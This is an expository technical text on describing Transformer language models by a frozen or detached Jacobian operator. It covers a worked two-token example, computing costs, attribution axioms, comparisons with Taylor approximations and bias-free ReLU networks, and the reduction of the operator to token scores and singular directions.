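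The four terms in the pre-norm form correspond to the residual stream passing through unchanged, the route through attention, the route through the feed-forward layer, and the route through both. The post-norm form has no term for an unchanged stream, because both normalisations rescale everything in it.

Some models, including Pythia and Phi-1.5, run attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel on the same stream. The fourth term then disappears, because the feed-forward layer doesn't receive the same layer's attention output. Atad and colleagues could not apply GlobEnc to Pythia or Phi-1.5 because of this arrangement, but the tensor method needs only a different formula for the layer. Their released code supports Pythia, Phi-1.5, OPT, Llama, BERT, RoBERTa and vision Transformers.

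For the whole model with $L$ layers, the operator is the product

$$\mathcal T=\mathcal T^{L}\,\mathcal T^{L-1}\cdots\mathcal T^{1}.$$

A pre-norm decoder also has a final normalisation, whose matrix multiplies the product on the left. Multiplying the result by $W_U\otimes I$ gives the logits. Expanding the full product gives a term for every route from the input to the output, as in the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues, but with normalisation and feed-forward layers included.

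For each output position, the stacked formula reduces to a sum over tokens,

$$y_i=\sum_j\mathcal T_{ij}\,x_j,$$

where $\mathcal T_{ij}$ is the $d\times d$ block of the operator that connects token $j$ to position $i$. In a decoder, the blocks with $j>i$ are zero because a position can't read from later ones. Models such as BERT add a position vector to each word's embedding before the first layer. The operator acts on that sum, so by linearity an analyst can split a token's contribution into a part from the word and a part from its position.

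An analyst can also multiply only some of the factors, to describe a few layers or heads. Golden likewise describes the detached Jacobian as the product of the layers' detached Jacobians. For inputs longer than one token, this product needs the matrices for all positions at each intermediate layer. The last position receives information from the others, so multiplying only its own matrices would leave that information out. Golden notes that a product of one matrix per layer holds for a single token, and that longer inputs add cross-token terms.

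### Biases

With biases included, the model's output is

$$\mathrm{vec}(F(X))=\mathcal T\,\mathrm{vec}(X)+\mathrm{vec}(B),$$

where $B$ collects the effect of all the biases. The operator itself keeps the form derived above, although its frozen values come from the real forward pass, in which the biases took part.

The biases enter $B$ in different ways. Those of the queries and keys affect only the attention weights and need no separate term. The bias of a head's values adds the same vector at every position, whatever the attention map, because each row of attention weights sums to one. A bias inside the feed-forward layer passes through the activation function, so its effect depends on the gate values:

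$$\mathrm{vec}(B_{\mathrm{FFN}})=\mathrm{vec}(B_{M_2})+(M_2^{\top}\otimes I)\,\Psi\,\mathrm{vec}(B_{M_1}).$$

Later parts of the model then transform these terms along with everything else in the stream. For a post-norm layer whose normalisations have biases $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the total is

$$b_{\mathrm{layer}}=\beta_2+\mathcal N_2\Big(b_{\mathrm{FFN}}+(\mathcal M+\mathcal I)\big(\beta_1+\mathcal N_1b_{\mathrm{attn}}\big)\Big),$$

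with every bias stacked into a vector. The formula printed in *TensorLens* has $\mathcal M$ in place of $\mathcal M+\mathcal I$, which omits the biases that travel along the residual connection. The bias term for the whole model follows by passing each layer's total through all the later layers. Since gates, attention weights and scales differ between texts, $B$ does too, even though the bias parameters are fixed.

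Atad and colleagues left out $B$ when they masked tokens to test their scores, but included it when they used the operator to predict outputs for new inputs. The token contributions to a logit add up to the logit minus its bias term.

Yang and colleagues objected to leaving the bias term unchanged because doing so can hide an effect of the input. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of 1 and the tokens together add −3. Its input is −2, so its output and gate are both 0, and the frozen calculation assigns zero to both the tokens and the bias. But without the tokens, the neuron would have output 1. Yang and colleagues therefore assign the bias the output it would have produced alone, 1, and assign the remaining −1 to the tokens.

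They divide this remainder among the tokens in proportion to each token's signed contribution to the neuron's input. They prove that this is the only choice for which the score of a group of tokens always equals the sum of its members' scores. The division becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, so they then use the contributions' absolute values.

The revised scores did better in tests of how far the probability of the predicted label fell after deleting the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. The result rose from 48.9 to 57.7 on sentences from film reviews and from 81.6 to 87.1 on full-length reviews. In translation, with four tokens deleted, it rose only from 67.0 to 68.0. The revised scores are no longer products of the frozen operator and the embeddings, because the new rule moves part of the bias term onto the tokens.

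### A two-token example

This example is small enough to work through by hand. The model has two tokens with one channel each, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$. It has one attention head and one feed-forward layer, each with a residual connection. It has no biases, and it omits normalisation because dividing a single number by its own size would leave only its sign.

The attention score between position 2 and token $j$ is $\tfrac{\ln3}{2}\,x_2x_j$. The scores are therefore $\ln 3$ for the first token and $2\ln 3$ for the second. Their exponentials are 3 and 9, so the attention weights are $3/12=0.25$ and $9/12=0.75$. With a value weight of 1, the head outputs

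$$0.25\times1+0.75\times2=1.75,$$

and the residual connection adds $x_2=2$ to make 3.75.

The feed-forward layer has an input weight of $\ln3/3.75$, so the input to the activation function is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The activation function is Swish, also known as SiLU, whose gate value here is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ln 3}}=\frac{1}{1+\tfrac13}=0.75.$$

The output weight, $3.75/\ln3$, is the inverse of the input weight, so the two cancel and the layer outputs $0.75\times3.75=2.8125$. Adding the residual gives the final value at position 2, $3.75+2.8125=6.5625$.

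To build the operator, take the same steps with the weights 0.25 and 0.75 and the gate 0.75 as constants. Attention with its residual connection maps $(x_1,x_2)$ to $0.25x_1+1.75x_2$. The feed-forward layer with its residual connection multiplies this by $1+0.75=1.75$. The result is

$$1.75\times(0.25,\;1.75)=(0.4375,\;3.0625),$$

and applying it to the tokens gives

$$0.4375\times1+3.0625\times2=0.4375+6.125=6.5625,$$

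which is the model's output. The first token contributes 0.4375 and the second 6.125. The second token's share is about 93%, although its attention weight was 75%, because the residual connection also carries $x_2$ forward and $x_2$ is twice as large as $x_1$.

The operator for both positions has a row for each. The first position can attend only to itself, so attention and the residual connection double $x_1$ to 2. The input to Swish is then about 0.586 and its gate value about 0.642, which gives

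$$\mathcal T=\begin{pmatrix}1.642&0\\0&1.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0.25&1.75\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}3.285&0\\0.4375&3.0625\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left matrix is $\mathcal M+\mathcal I$ and the right one is $\mathcal A+\mathcal I$. The two positions share the same feed-forward weights, but their gates differ, so the diagonal entries of the left matrix also differ.

### The same operator by differentiation

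Golden gets the operator without writing down any of these matrices. Software such as PyTorch computes derivatives automatically by recording the operations of the forward pass and applying the chain rule to them. PyTorch's "detach" command keeps a quantity's value but treats it as a constant when taking derivatives.

Golden applies this command to the softmax weights, the normalisation scales and the gate values of Swish or GELU, while the vectors they multiply remain variables. This does not change the forward pass, so the model's prediction stays the same. The Jacobian the software then returns is the detached Jacobian.

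To see why this Jacobian equals the frozen operator, collect all the attention weights, gate values and scales in a list $c(x)$. A model without biases has the form $f(x)=M(c(x))\,x$, where $M$ is the product of the matrices for its parts. By the product rule, its ordinary Jacobian is

$$J(x)=M(c)+\sum_k\left(\frac{\partial M}{\partial c_k}\,x\right)\frac{\partial c_k}{\partial x}.$$

The sum is the effect of the input on the listed factors. Detaching sets every $\partial c_k/\partial x$ to zero, which leaves $M(c)$. In the two-token example, the remaining function is $1.75\,(0.25x_1+1.75x_2)$, and its derivatives are 0.4375 and 3.0625.

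The two routes agree only if they freeze the same factors, including the same branch of SwiGLU. If the analyst leaves one scale attached, part of the sum remains. The derivative drops any biases, along with all other constants. Running the frozen model on an all-zero input recovers the term $B$.

Atad and colleagues use this equivalence themselves. Their derivation describes the operator as a product of large matrices, but their program patches the model with stored attention maps, gates and scales and computes its Jacobian. Golden's output has one matrix for each input token,

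$$y=\sum_j J_j^{+}x_j,$$

where $y$ is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. If the factors match, $J_j^{+}$ is the block $\mathcal T_{nj}$, for the last position $n$.

Arcadia Science (2025) traces the use of Jacobians as exact descriptions of networks to work on an "extended data Jacobian matrix" for simpler networks with linear layers and ReLU. In 2023, Yang and colleagues noticed that when they cut off the gradients of a Transformer's attention weights and normalisation scales, the remaining gradient equalled the matrices in their decomposition.

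They used the same technique to check how much freezing leaves out. In the classifier for film-review sentences, the gradient that reached the input through attention weights and scales alone had an average size of 0.0006, compared with 10.35 through the parts that stay variable. In translation the figures were much closer, at 2.26 and 15.05. But a path through a value vector in one layer and an attention weight in another belongs to neither group, so the comparison can understate the influence of the frozen factors.

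### Computing cost

For 128 tokens and BERT-base's width of 768, $nd$ is 98,304, so the full operator has $(nd)^2$, or about 9.7 billion, entries and takes up 39 GB at four bytes per entry. In a decoder, almost half of the entries are zero.

Most uses need only one output position, such as the last one in a decoder. The slice of the operator for that position has $nd^2$ entries, or about 75 million, which take up 0.3 GB. Atad and colleagues compute only this slice in their experiments.

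The time depends on the number of passes through the frozen model. A backward pass, which applies the chain rule from one output number back to all the inputs, gives one row of the operator. A forward pass on an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one column. For 128 tokens and 768 channels, the requirements are as follows:

| Result | Passes | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Full operator | 98,304 forward or backward | 9.7 billion |
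| Slice for one output position | 768 backward | 75 million |
| Gradient of one logit in the frozen model | 1 backward | 98,304 |

The last row is enough to compute the contributions to that logit, since multiplying each token's part of the gradient by its embedding gives one number per token. Studying the matrices themselves takes much more memory and computation. Atad and colleagues propose computing the full tensor in batches of columns, which takes longer but means the GPU never has to hold all of it.

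Even with these savings, Atad and colleagues limited their experiments to models of up to about a billion parameters and inputs of moderate length. They cite GPU memory as the main obstacle. Golden used larger models with much shorter inputs, and reports that the computation took about 10 seconds for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B, at single precision on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. With 3,072 channels, this slice has 75 million entries, the same number as the slice for 128 tokens and 768 channels.

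The largest model in the published paper is Qwen 3 14B, which took 20 seconds for the same text at double precision on a GPU with 40 GB of memory. Fourteen billion weights at eight bytes each need 112 GB, so the GPU can't have held them all at once at that precision. Golden had earlier reported results for Llama 3.3 70B compressed to four bits per weight.

For longer inputs, Golden uses Lanczos iteration, a method that finds the directions in which a matrix stretches vectors the most. It only needs to multiply the matrix and its transpose by vectors, which the frozen model can do without storing the matrix, but a few directions reconstruct the output only approximately. Golden computed the 16 strongest directions for each token in Gemma 3 4B for inputs of up to 100 tokens. When computing only the strongest direction per token, the longest input was just over 400 tokens on a GPU with 80 GB.

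Passing each token's contribution forward through the model, as DecompX does, also avoids storing the operator. Yang and colleagues did this, and their basic decomposition took 0.06 seconds per film-review sentence, compared with 1.04 seconds for integrated gradients. For full reviews, the decomposition took 0.82 seconds and integrated gradients took 58 seconds.

The analyst has to repeat these computations for every new text. Long prompts are especially difficult if the analyst wants the matrices themselves. At 100,000 tokens, the slice for one output position in Llama 3.2 3B would have about 940 billion entries and take up nearly 4 TB at single precision.

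## What it means that the operator reproduces the output exactly

Golden checked the detached Jacobian by multiplying it by the input embeddings and comparing the result with the model's output vector. In double precision, the length of the difference was less than 10⁻¹³ of the length of the output for models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B. The paper describes 10⁻¹³ as about 50 times machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number that double precision can represent, but it is about 450 times. The figure of 50 matches the error of around 10⁻¹⁴ that Golden also reports.

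The small differences between the operator's output and the model's come from rounding. In the earlier version of the paper, Golden found relative errors of about 10⁻³ at half precision and 10⁻⁶ at single precision, so the error shrinks as numerical precision increases. If the operator had left out part of the computation, higher precision would not have removed the error.

Since the construction guarantees a match, comparing the operator's output with the model's is a useful test of the program that computes the operator. In the two-token example, an analyst who froze the attention weights but forgot to freeze the gate would get 7.33 instead of 6.5625 and would know something was wrong.

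### Many operators give the same output

The frozen operator in the two-token example was (0.4375, 3.0625), which gives 6.5625 when applied to the input (1, 2). The operator (6.5625, 0) gives the same output but credits all of it to the first token, while (0, 3.28125) credits all of it to the second. Any pair of weights with $w_1+2w_2=6.5625$ reproduces the output exactly.

If $Mx=f(x)$, then $M+N$ also reproduces the output for every matrix $N$ with $Nx=0$. Larger models allow much more freedom in choosing $N$. For eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B, the operator for the last position has about 75 million entries, but reproducing the output imposes only 3,072 equations, one for each output number. Each equation involves 24,576 unknown entries.

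Golden adds that the detached Jacobian also reproduces the intermediate outputs of layers, attention and feed-forward parts. Matching these outputs does not rule out the operator (6.5625, 0), because it is 1.75 times (3.75, 0), which correctly gives the value 3.75 that the example model holds after attention. It is ruled out by the further requirement that the head use its real attention weights, 0.25 and 0.75, and that the residual connection carry $x_2$ forward unchanged.

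So the case for the frozen operator rests on how the analyst builds it, from the model's weights and the values it computed on the way. That requirement excludes most of the alternatives, but it leaves open which branch of SwiGLU to freeze. Take one SwiGLU unit, $\mathrm{Swish}(p)\cdot q$, with $p=\ln3$ and $q=4$. The gate value of Swish is 0.75, so $\mathrm{Swish}(p)$ is about 0.824 and the unit outputs 3.296. At least three operators have some claim to describe it:

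| Constant | Weights on $(p,q)$ | Credit to $p$ | Credit to $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{Swish}(p)$ | (0, 0.824) | 0 | 3.296 |
| $q$ and the gate value | (3, 0) | 3.296 | 0 |
| Average of the two rows above | (1.5, 0.412) | 1.648 | 1.648 |

Golden uses the first convention for SwiGLU, and some relevance propagation rules use the last. The choice matters when different tokens supply $p$ and $q$. If one token alone determines $p$ and another alone determines $q$, changing the convention moves the entire 3.296 from one token to the other. The three conventions agree on the tokens' contributions if every token supplies the same proportion of $p$ as of $q$.

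Normalisation allows a similar choice. Suppose two tokens contribute (2, 1) and (1, −1) to a vector, making it (3, 0) before the model divides it by its scale. The frozen operator divides both contributions by that scale. Another operator could first remove the part of each contribution that is perpendicular to the total, leaving (2, 0) and (1, 0). The total is the same, but if a later layer uses the second channel, the two tokens have opposite effects through that channel under the first operator and none under the second.

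### What could justify one choice

One possible criterion is that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) lists this as a standard axiom, called implementation invariance. Always freezing the same branch of a gated layer violates it. For example, in a gated layer without an activation function, each unit computes $p\cdot q$. Swapping the weights of the two branches doesn't change the function, but it moves all the credit from $q$ to $p$.

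The swap changes only which branch has which label, so freezing can't be defended here by arguing that a description of a network's internal computation should depend on its internals. That argument is a fair defence of freezing in general, since two networks that reach the same answer by different routes arguably should be described differently.

Other axioms also leave the choice of operator open. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which proposed integrated gradients, relies on completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at a baseline. With a baseline of $p=q=0$, all three operators in the table satisfy this, because completeness is then the same as the reconstruction property.

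*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) adds three conditions. Attributions must combine linearly when functions do, a variable that doesn't affect the function must get a score of zero, and no variable may get a negative score if the function never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. The paper proves that the methods meeting all the conditions are averages of monotone path methods. A path method moves from the baseline to the input and credits each variable with the change in output that occurs while that variable moves. The path is monotone if no variable reverses direction along it.

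All three rows of the table belong to this family. Moving $p$ first has no effect, because $q$ is still zero. The output then rises to 3.296 as $q$ moves, so this path attributes the whole output to $q$. Moving $q$ first attributes it all to $p$, and averaging the two paths attributes half to each. Integrated gradients uses a straight path, which gives a fourth split of about 1.82 for $p$ and 1.48 for $q$.

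A different approach is to find the linear function that best fits the model near the input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common attribution methods can be understood as such fits, each over its own kind of neighbourhood. They also prove that no explanation fits well over every neighbourhood unless the model belongs to the same simple class as the explanation. They therefore argue that looking for the best explanation is meaningless without saying which neighbourhood matters. The frozen operator is constructed without specifying a neighbourhood.

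Han and colleagues suggest that a method should at least recover the model when the model is linear. Freezing meets this standard because a linear model has nothing to freeze. A rule that always credits the first token fails, and so does the matrix $f(x)x^{\top}/(x^{\top}x)$, which reproduces the output of any model $f$. But a linear model has no products of two input-dependent numbers, so this standard can't tell us how to divide credit for such a product between its factors.

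The mere existence of an exact linear operator doesn't distinguish one function from another, because every function has one at every nonzero input. It is therefore trivial by the definition in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), which starts from all the functions that a user considers possible and that agree with the model's prediction at $x_0$. An explanation is trivial if it rules out none of these functions, and informative if it restricts the predictions they could make on other inputs.

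Even the particular entries of the operator rule out nothing on their own. Let $A_0$ be an operator with $A_0x_0=f(x_0)$, and let $g$ be any other function with the same output at $x_0$. Then $g(x)=A(x)\,x$ for

$$A(x)=A_0+\frac{\big(g(x)-A_0x\big)\,x^{\top}}{x^{\top}x},$$

and at $x_0$ the second term vanishes, leaving $A_0$. So $g$ can have the same frozen operator as the model and behave differently everywhere else. The operator becomes informative only together with knowledge of the architecture and weights, which limits how the frozen factors can change from one input to the next.

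### Bias-free ReLU networks

Most of this ambiguity disappears in one class of networks. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) studied networks that remove noise from images in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*. These networks have ReLU activations and no additive constants, so multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ doesn't change which neurons are on, and the output is also multiplied by $\alpha$: $f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)$. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if $f(\alpha x)=\alpha^kf(x)$, so these networks are homogeneous of degree 1.

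Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions then connects the output to the derivative. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha=1$ gives

$$J(x)\,x=k\,f(x).$$

*Learning Gradients of Homogeneous Functions* (2026) uses the identity to recover a function from its gradient. ReLU has no derivative at zero, but *Homogeneous Artificial Neural Network* (2023) gives a version of the theorem in which the identity holds almost everywhere for functions with such kinks. For a bias-free ReLU network, $k=1$, so the ordinary Jacobian times the input equals the output.

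The same matrix also gives the exact output for some other inputs. For example, let $f(x)=\max(0,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,x_1-x_2)$. At (3, 1), the output is $4+2=6$ and the Jacobian is (2, 0), which multiplied by the input also gives 6. As long as $x_1>|x_2|$, both neurons stay on and (2, 0) gives the exact output. At (1, 3), the second neuron is off and the Jacobian is (1, 1). The function is piecewise linear, meaning that it is linear within each region.

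At most one operator can reproduce the output at $x$ and at every nearby input. Such an operator $M$ must satisfy $M\delta=f(x+\delta)-f(x)$ for all small $\delta$, and only the Jacobian can do this. The operators (1, 3) and (0, 6) also give 6 at the input (3, 1), but at (4, 1), where the output is 8, they give 7 and 6.

Mohan and colleagues used this structure to interpret the network as a filter. Each row of the Jacobian gives the weights the network uses to average noisy pixels into an estimate of one clean pixel, and the network doesn't average across edges in the image. Removing the constants also helped the networks handle stronger noise than they were trained on. After training on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, an ordinary network did poorly at 90, while its bias-free counterpart still worked well. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional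 Denoiser* (2026) builds on the same scaling argument for a newer design.

If the network has biases, its output on each region is $A_xx+b_x$. The Jacobian $A_x$ still describes how the output changes with the input, but the product $A_xx$ leaves out $b_x$.

Hesse and colleagues prove that in a network that is homogeneous of degree 1, multiplying each input by its derivative gives the same attributions as integrated gradients from a zero baseline. This method therefore satisfies the same axioms, including implementation invariance. Freezing the gates in these networks also gives the same attributions.

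### Why Transformers are different

A Transformer isn't homogeneous of degree 1, so doubling its input doesn't generally double its output. Doubling the input to Swish from 2 to 4 more than doubles its output, from 1.76 to 3.93. Scaling the input to normalisation leaves its output unchanged, so its degree is 0. Attention weights change with the size of the queries and keys. Golden calls the decoder "adaptively" homogeneous once the nonlinear terms are detached, but only the copy with those terms frozen has this property, because it is linear by construction.

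The frozen operator of a Transformer is therefore exact at only one input. Golden calls this "pointwise" linearity, to distinguish it from the piecewise linearity of ReLU networks. In the earlier version of the paper, Golden used the term "locally linear" but acknowledged that the operator fails at nearby inputs. In the two-token example, raising $x_2$ from 2 to 2.1 changes the frozen operator from (0.4375, 3.0625) to about (0.387, 3.136). The gates and attention weights vary smoothly, so the operator does not stay the same over any region, however small.

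### The ordinary Jacobian and the Taylor approximation

The ordinary Jacobian gives a different linear description, the first-order Taylor approximation $f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J(x)\delta$. Computing it for the two-token example starts with the feed-forward layer. With a frozen gate, the layer and its residual connection multiply any change in their input by 1.75. The Jacobian also includes the gate's response to the change, which adds $\ln3\times0.75\times0.25\approx0.206$ to this factor, for a total of 1.956.

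Attention needs the same treatment. Let $d$ be the first attention score minus the second:

$$d=\tfrac{\ln3}{2}\,x_2(x_1-x_2).$$

When $d$ rises, the first token's weight rises at a rate of $0.25\times0.75=0.1875$. The head's output falls at the same rate, because weight moves from the value 2 to the value 1. The derivative of $d$ is $\ln3\approx1.099$ with respect to $x_1$ and $-\tfrac32\ln3\approx-1.648$ with respect to $x_2$. The slopes of the attention step, including its residual connection, are therefore

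$$0.25-0.1875\times1.099\approx0.044,\qquad 1.75+0.1875\times1.648\approx2.059.$$

Multiplying both by 1.956 gives the ordinary Jacobian, about (0.086, 4.027). A small change to the first token affects the output much less than its frozen weight of 0.4375 suggests, because raising $x_1$ also shifts attention towards the smaller of the two values.

Applied to the input, this Jacobian gives $0.086+2\times4.027\approx8.14$, well above the model's output of 6.5625. Golden found the same kind of mismatch in real models. The derivative can still describe the model well near the input. Written as a function of the whole input, the Taylor approximation is the Jacobian times the input plus a constant, here $6.5625-8.14\approx-1.58$, and with that constant it is also exact at the input.

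The frozen operator divides the whole output among the tokens but has the wrong slope, while the Taylor approximation has the right slope but leaves a constant that isn't assigned to any token. A linear map without a constant can match both the model's output $f(x)$ and its slope $J(x)$ only if $J(x)x=f(x)$. Bias-free ReLU networks meet this condition, but Transformers don't.

The difference is visible after small changes to the example input:

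| Input | Model | Frozen operator | Taylor approximation | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 6.5625 | 6.5625 | 6.5625 | 6.5625 |
| (1.1, 2) | 6.574 | 6.606 | 6.571 | 6.5625 |
| (1, 2.05) | 6.766 | 6.716 | 6.764 | 6.5625 |
| (1, 2.1) | 6.972 | 6.869 | 6.965 | 6.5625 |

The last column is for a baseline that always predicts the original output, whatever the input. This baseline is more accurate than the frozen operator when $x_1$ changes, but less accurate when $x_2$ changes. Halving the change in $x_2$ from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly halves the frozen operator's error, from 0.103 to 0.050, and reduces the Taylor approximation's error to about a quarter, from 0.0070 to 0.0018.

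### The error bound in TensorLens

Atad and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee for nearby inputs. Their Proposition 1 concerns the operator $\mathcal T_X$, computed at input $X$ and applied, with its bias term, to a changed input $X+\epsilon$. If $F$ is the model, the error is at most

$$\lVert\mathcal T_X\rVert\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert+\lVert F(X+\epsilon)-F(X)\rVert.$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The operator and its bias term give $F(X)$ at the original input, so the error at the new input is the difference between the change the operator predicts, $\mathcal T_X\epsilon$, and the actual change in the model's output, $F(X+\epsilon)-F(X)$. The length of this difference is at most the sum of the lengths of the two changes.

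This argument holds for every affine map that matches the output at $X$, including the operator that attributes the whole output to the first token. It doesn't depend on attention, gates or normalisation. For the constant map, the first term is zero, so the bound is smaller than for the frozen operator. When $x_2$ rises to 2.1 in the example, the proposition bounds the error at 0.72 for the frozen operator and 0.41 for the constant map. The actual errors are 0.10 and 0.41, so the frozen operator predicts better in this case, but that can't be concluded from the proposition.

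Atad and colleagues write that methods which omit some of the model's parameters generally can't produce such bounds. This is true of methods that don't reproduce the output, but any method that does reproduce it can give such a bound. They also bound $\lVert\mathcal T_X\rVert$ by multiplying a limit for each layer, based on the sizes of its weights and the smallest spread of the vectors entering normalisation. Their printed formula divides by the variance, whereas the operator divides by the standard deviation. The product grows quickly with depth. For example, a limit of 4 per layer would give a bound of almost 17 million after 12 layers.

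A true derivative comes with a stronger guarantee. If $K$ bounds the model's second derivatives near the input, the error of the Taylor approximation is at most $\tfrac K2\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2$, which explains why halving the step cut it to a quarter. For a frozen operator $M$, the same reasoning gives

$$\lVert M-J\rVert\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert+\tfrac K2\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2.$$

This bound does distinguish between operators, because it depends on how far each one is from the ordinary Jacobian. In the example, $M-J$ is about (0.351, −0.965). An analyst can compute both matrices for a real model and measure the difference between them.

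### Whether nearby inputs matter

Golden accepts that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance from the input, but argues that this matters less for language models. Their inputs are tokens, each with a fixed embedding, and the vectors between those embeddings don't represent words, so there is no obvious need to know how the model would respond to them.

The argument has some force, and it counts against derivatives as well. Replacing a word moves its embedding a long way, and a guarantee about very small steps says little about that. Suppose the vocabulary of the two-token model also contains tokens with embeddings 3 and −1, and one of them replaces the first token:

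| New first token | Model | Frozen operator | Taylor approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.55 | 7.44 | 6.73 |
| −1 | 6.84 | 5.69 | 6.39 |

The frozen operator is closer in the first case and the Taylor approximation in the second. Neither is accurate.

But discreteness doesn't make the frozen operator valid at the inputs that do exist. Someone who asks why the model chose "most" usually wants to know what it would have done with a different word or without "Marin", and those inputs are further away than the ones Golden sets aside. The definition that Günther and colleagues use is relevant here because it concerns predictions on other inputs drawn from the data, however far away. They prove that even true gradients are uninformative if the function could be any differentiable function, and become informative only when its gradients and curvature are low. Their results are for tabular data,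 but Golden's description of the model as highly curved suggests that language models don't meet that condition.

The reply also applies only to text. Atad and colleagues test their operator on image Transformers, whose inputs are patches of pixels that can change by small amounts.

Both groups also apply their operators to inputs other than the ones they were computed from. Golden multiplies the embeddings of new sentences by an operator computed on "The Golden Gate" to steer the model towards that subject, and Atad and colleagues average operators from several prompts to predict the answers to others. Exact reconstruction at the original input does not show that either method will work, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

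## Reducing the operator to token scores and main directions

For the last position of the Marin sentence in Llama 3.2 3B, the frozen operator has eight blocks, one for each word and one for the marker at the start of the text. Each block is a table of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers, too many to read. Atad and colleagues reduce each block to a single number, which gives a table of token scores like an attention map. Golden instead looks for the few directions in which a block stretches vectors most and translates those directions into words.

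### Three scores for each token

The simplest reduction ignores the embeddings and measures only the size of the block that connects token $j$ to position $i$:

$$T^{\mathrm{Norm}}_{ij}=\lVert\mathcal T_{ij}\rVert.$$

The symbol Atad and colleagues use here usually stands for the spectral norm, as it does in their error bound. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen any vector. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, reflects what the matrix does to a typical vector with a random direction. With either norm, the score shows how strongly the model could pass on information from position $j$. A token with a high score can still contribute nothing if the block sends its embedding to zero.

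The other two scores use the embedding. One takes the dot product of each token's contribution with the output vector $y_i$:

$$T^{\mathrm{IO}}_{ij}=y_i^{\top}\,\mathcal T_{ij}\,x_j.$$

Without biases, the contributions add up to $y_i$, so these scores add up to $y_i^{\top}y_i$, the squared length of the output. With biases, the total is $y_i^{\top}y_i$ minus the dot product of $y_i$ with the bias term. A contribution that points against the output gets a negative score, whereas ALTI would give it zero.

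The last score replaces the output vector with the direction of a chosen token or class $c$. If $w_c$ is the column for $c$ in the classifier or unembedding matrix as Atad and colleagues write it, then

$$T^{\mathrm{CLS}}_{(c,i)j}=w_c^{\top}\,\mathcal T_{ij}\,x_j.$$

These scores add up to the logit of $c$ minus its bias term, provided that the operator includes any final normalisation.

A small example shows how far the three can disagree. Suppose the last position receives information from two tokens with two channels each:

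$$\mathcal T_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad x_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathcal T_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad x_2=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output is (3, 3). Let the chosen class have the direction $w_c=(2,-1)$.

| | Contribution | Spectral norm | With the output vector | With the class direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (2, 0) | 4 | 6 | 4 |
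| Token 2 | (1, 3) | 1 | 12 | −1 |
| Sum | (3, 3) | no meaning | 18, the squared length | 3, the logit |

Token 1 has the larger block, but token 2 supplies more of the output vector. Token 1 has the higher score for the class, and token 2's score is slightly negative.

An analyst who wants to know why Llama chose "most" needs the class score. The score with the output vector shows which words shaped the model's final state, whatever it then predicted. The norm describes the routes through the model but gives little information about the words that passed through them. It did worse than the score with the output vector in Atad and colleagues' masking tests on BERT and image models.

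In a language model, a token can raise the logit of "most" without making "most" more likely, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the output of the final softmax. Subtracting the class scores for "first" from those for "most" removes this effect and shows which tokens made one word more likely relative to the other.

The score with the output vector has a different weakness, because large channels dominate a squared length. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) points out that a few activations in Transformers are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. A token that feeds one of these channels may then get most of the credit, even if the channel has little to do with the choice of word. The score also measures the component of a token's contribution along $y_i$. If $y_i$ is the residual stream before a final RMSNorm, a small change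 in that direction has no effect on the logits, because RMSNorm removes the stream's length.

The two scores that use the embedding also take less compute, since each needs only one backward pass, whereas the straightforward way to get the norm is to compute the whole block.

### Singular value decomposition

A single number can't show what kind of information a block passes on. For that, Golden applies singular value decomposition to the block of each input token. Any matrix $M$ is a sum

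$$M=\sum_k s_k\,u_kv_k^{\top},\qquad s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge0,$$

in which the right singular vectors $v_k$ are perpendicular to one another and have length one, and so do the left singular vectors $u_k$. The matrix takes whatever part of its input lies along $v_k$, multiplies it by the singular value $s_k$ and sends it out along $u_k$.

Golden interprets the right vectors as the input features that drive the computation, and finds the tokens whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to them. The left vectors describe the output, so the unembedding matrix can turn them into scores over the vocabulary, as it does with the model's own output. The two sets of vectors differ a great deal in language models, but look alike in image-denoising networks because both input and output are images.

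Reversing the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the sum unchanged but turns the highest-scoring words into the lowest-scoring ones, so the decomposition alone doesn't determine which words score highest. An analyst can resolve this by choosing the signs that make $v_k\cdot x_j$ positive.

The token scores also have a simple form in these terms. The spectral norm is $s_1$, the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{\sum_k s_k^2}$, and the class score is

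$$w_c^{\top}Mx_j=\sum_k s_k\,(w_c\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

A direction therefore matters to a token's prediction only if it has a large singular value, the embedding points along it, and its output raises that token's score. Ostrow and colleagues use a similar identity to connect singular vectors with tokens.

The singular values alone leave out two of these three factors. For example, if the matrix is diagonal with entries 3 and 1 and the embedding is (0.1, 2), the first direction has the larger singular value but contributes only 0.3, while the second contributes 2.

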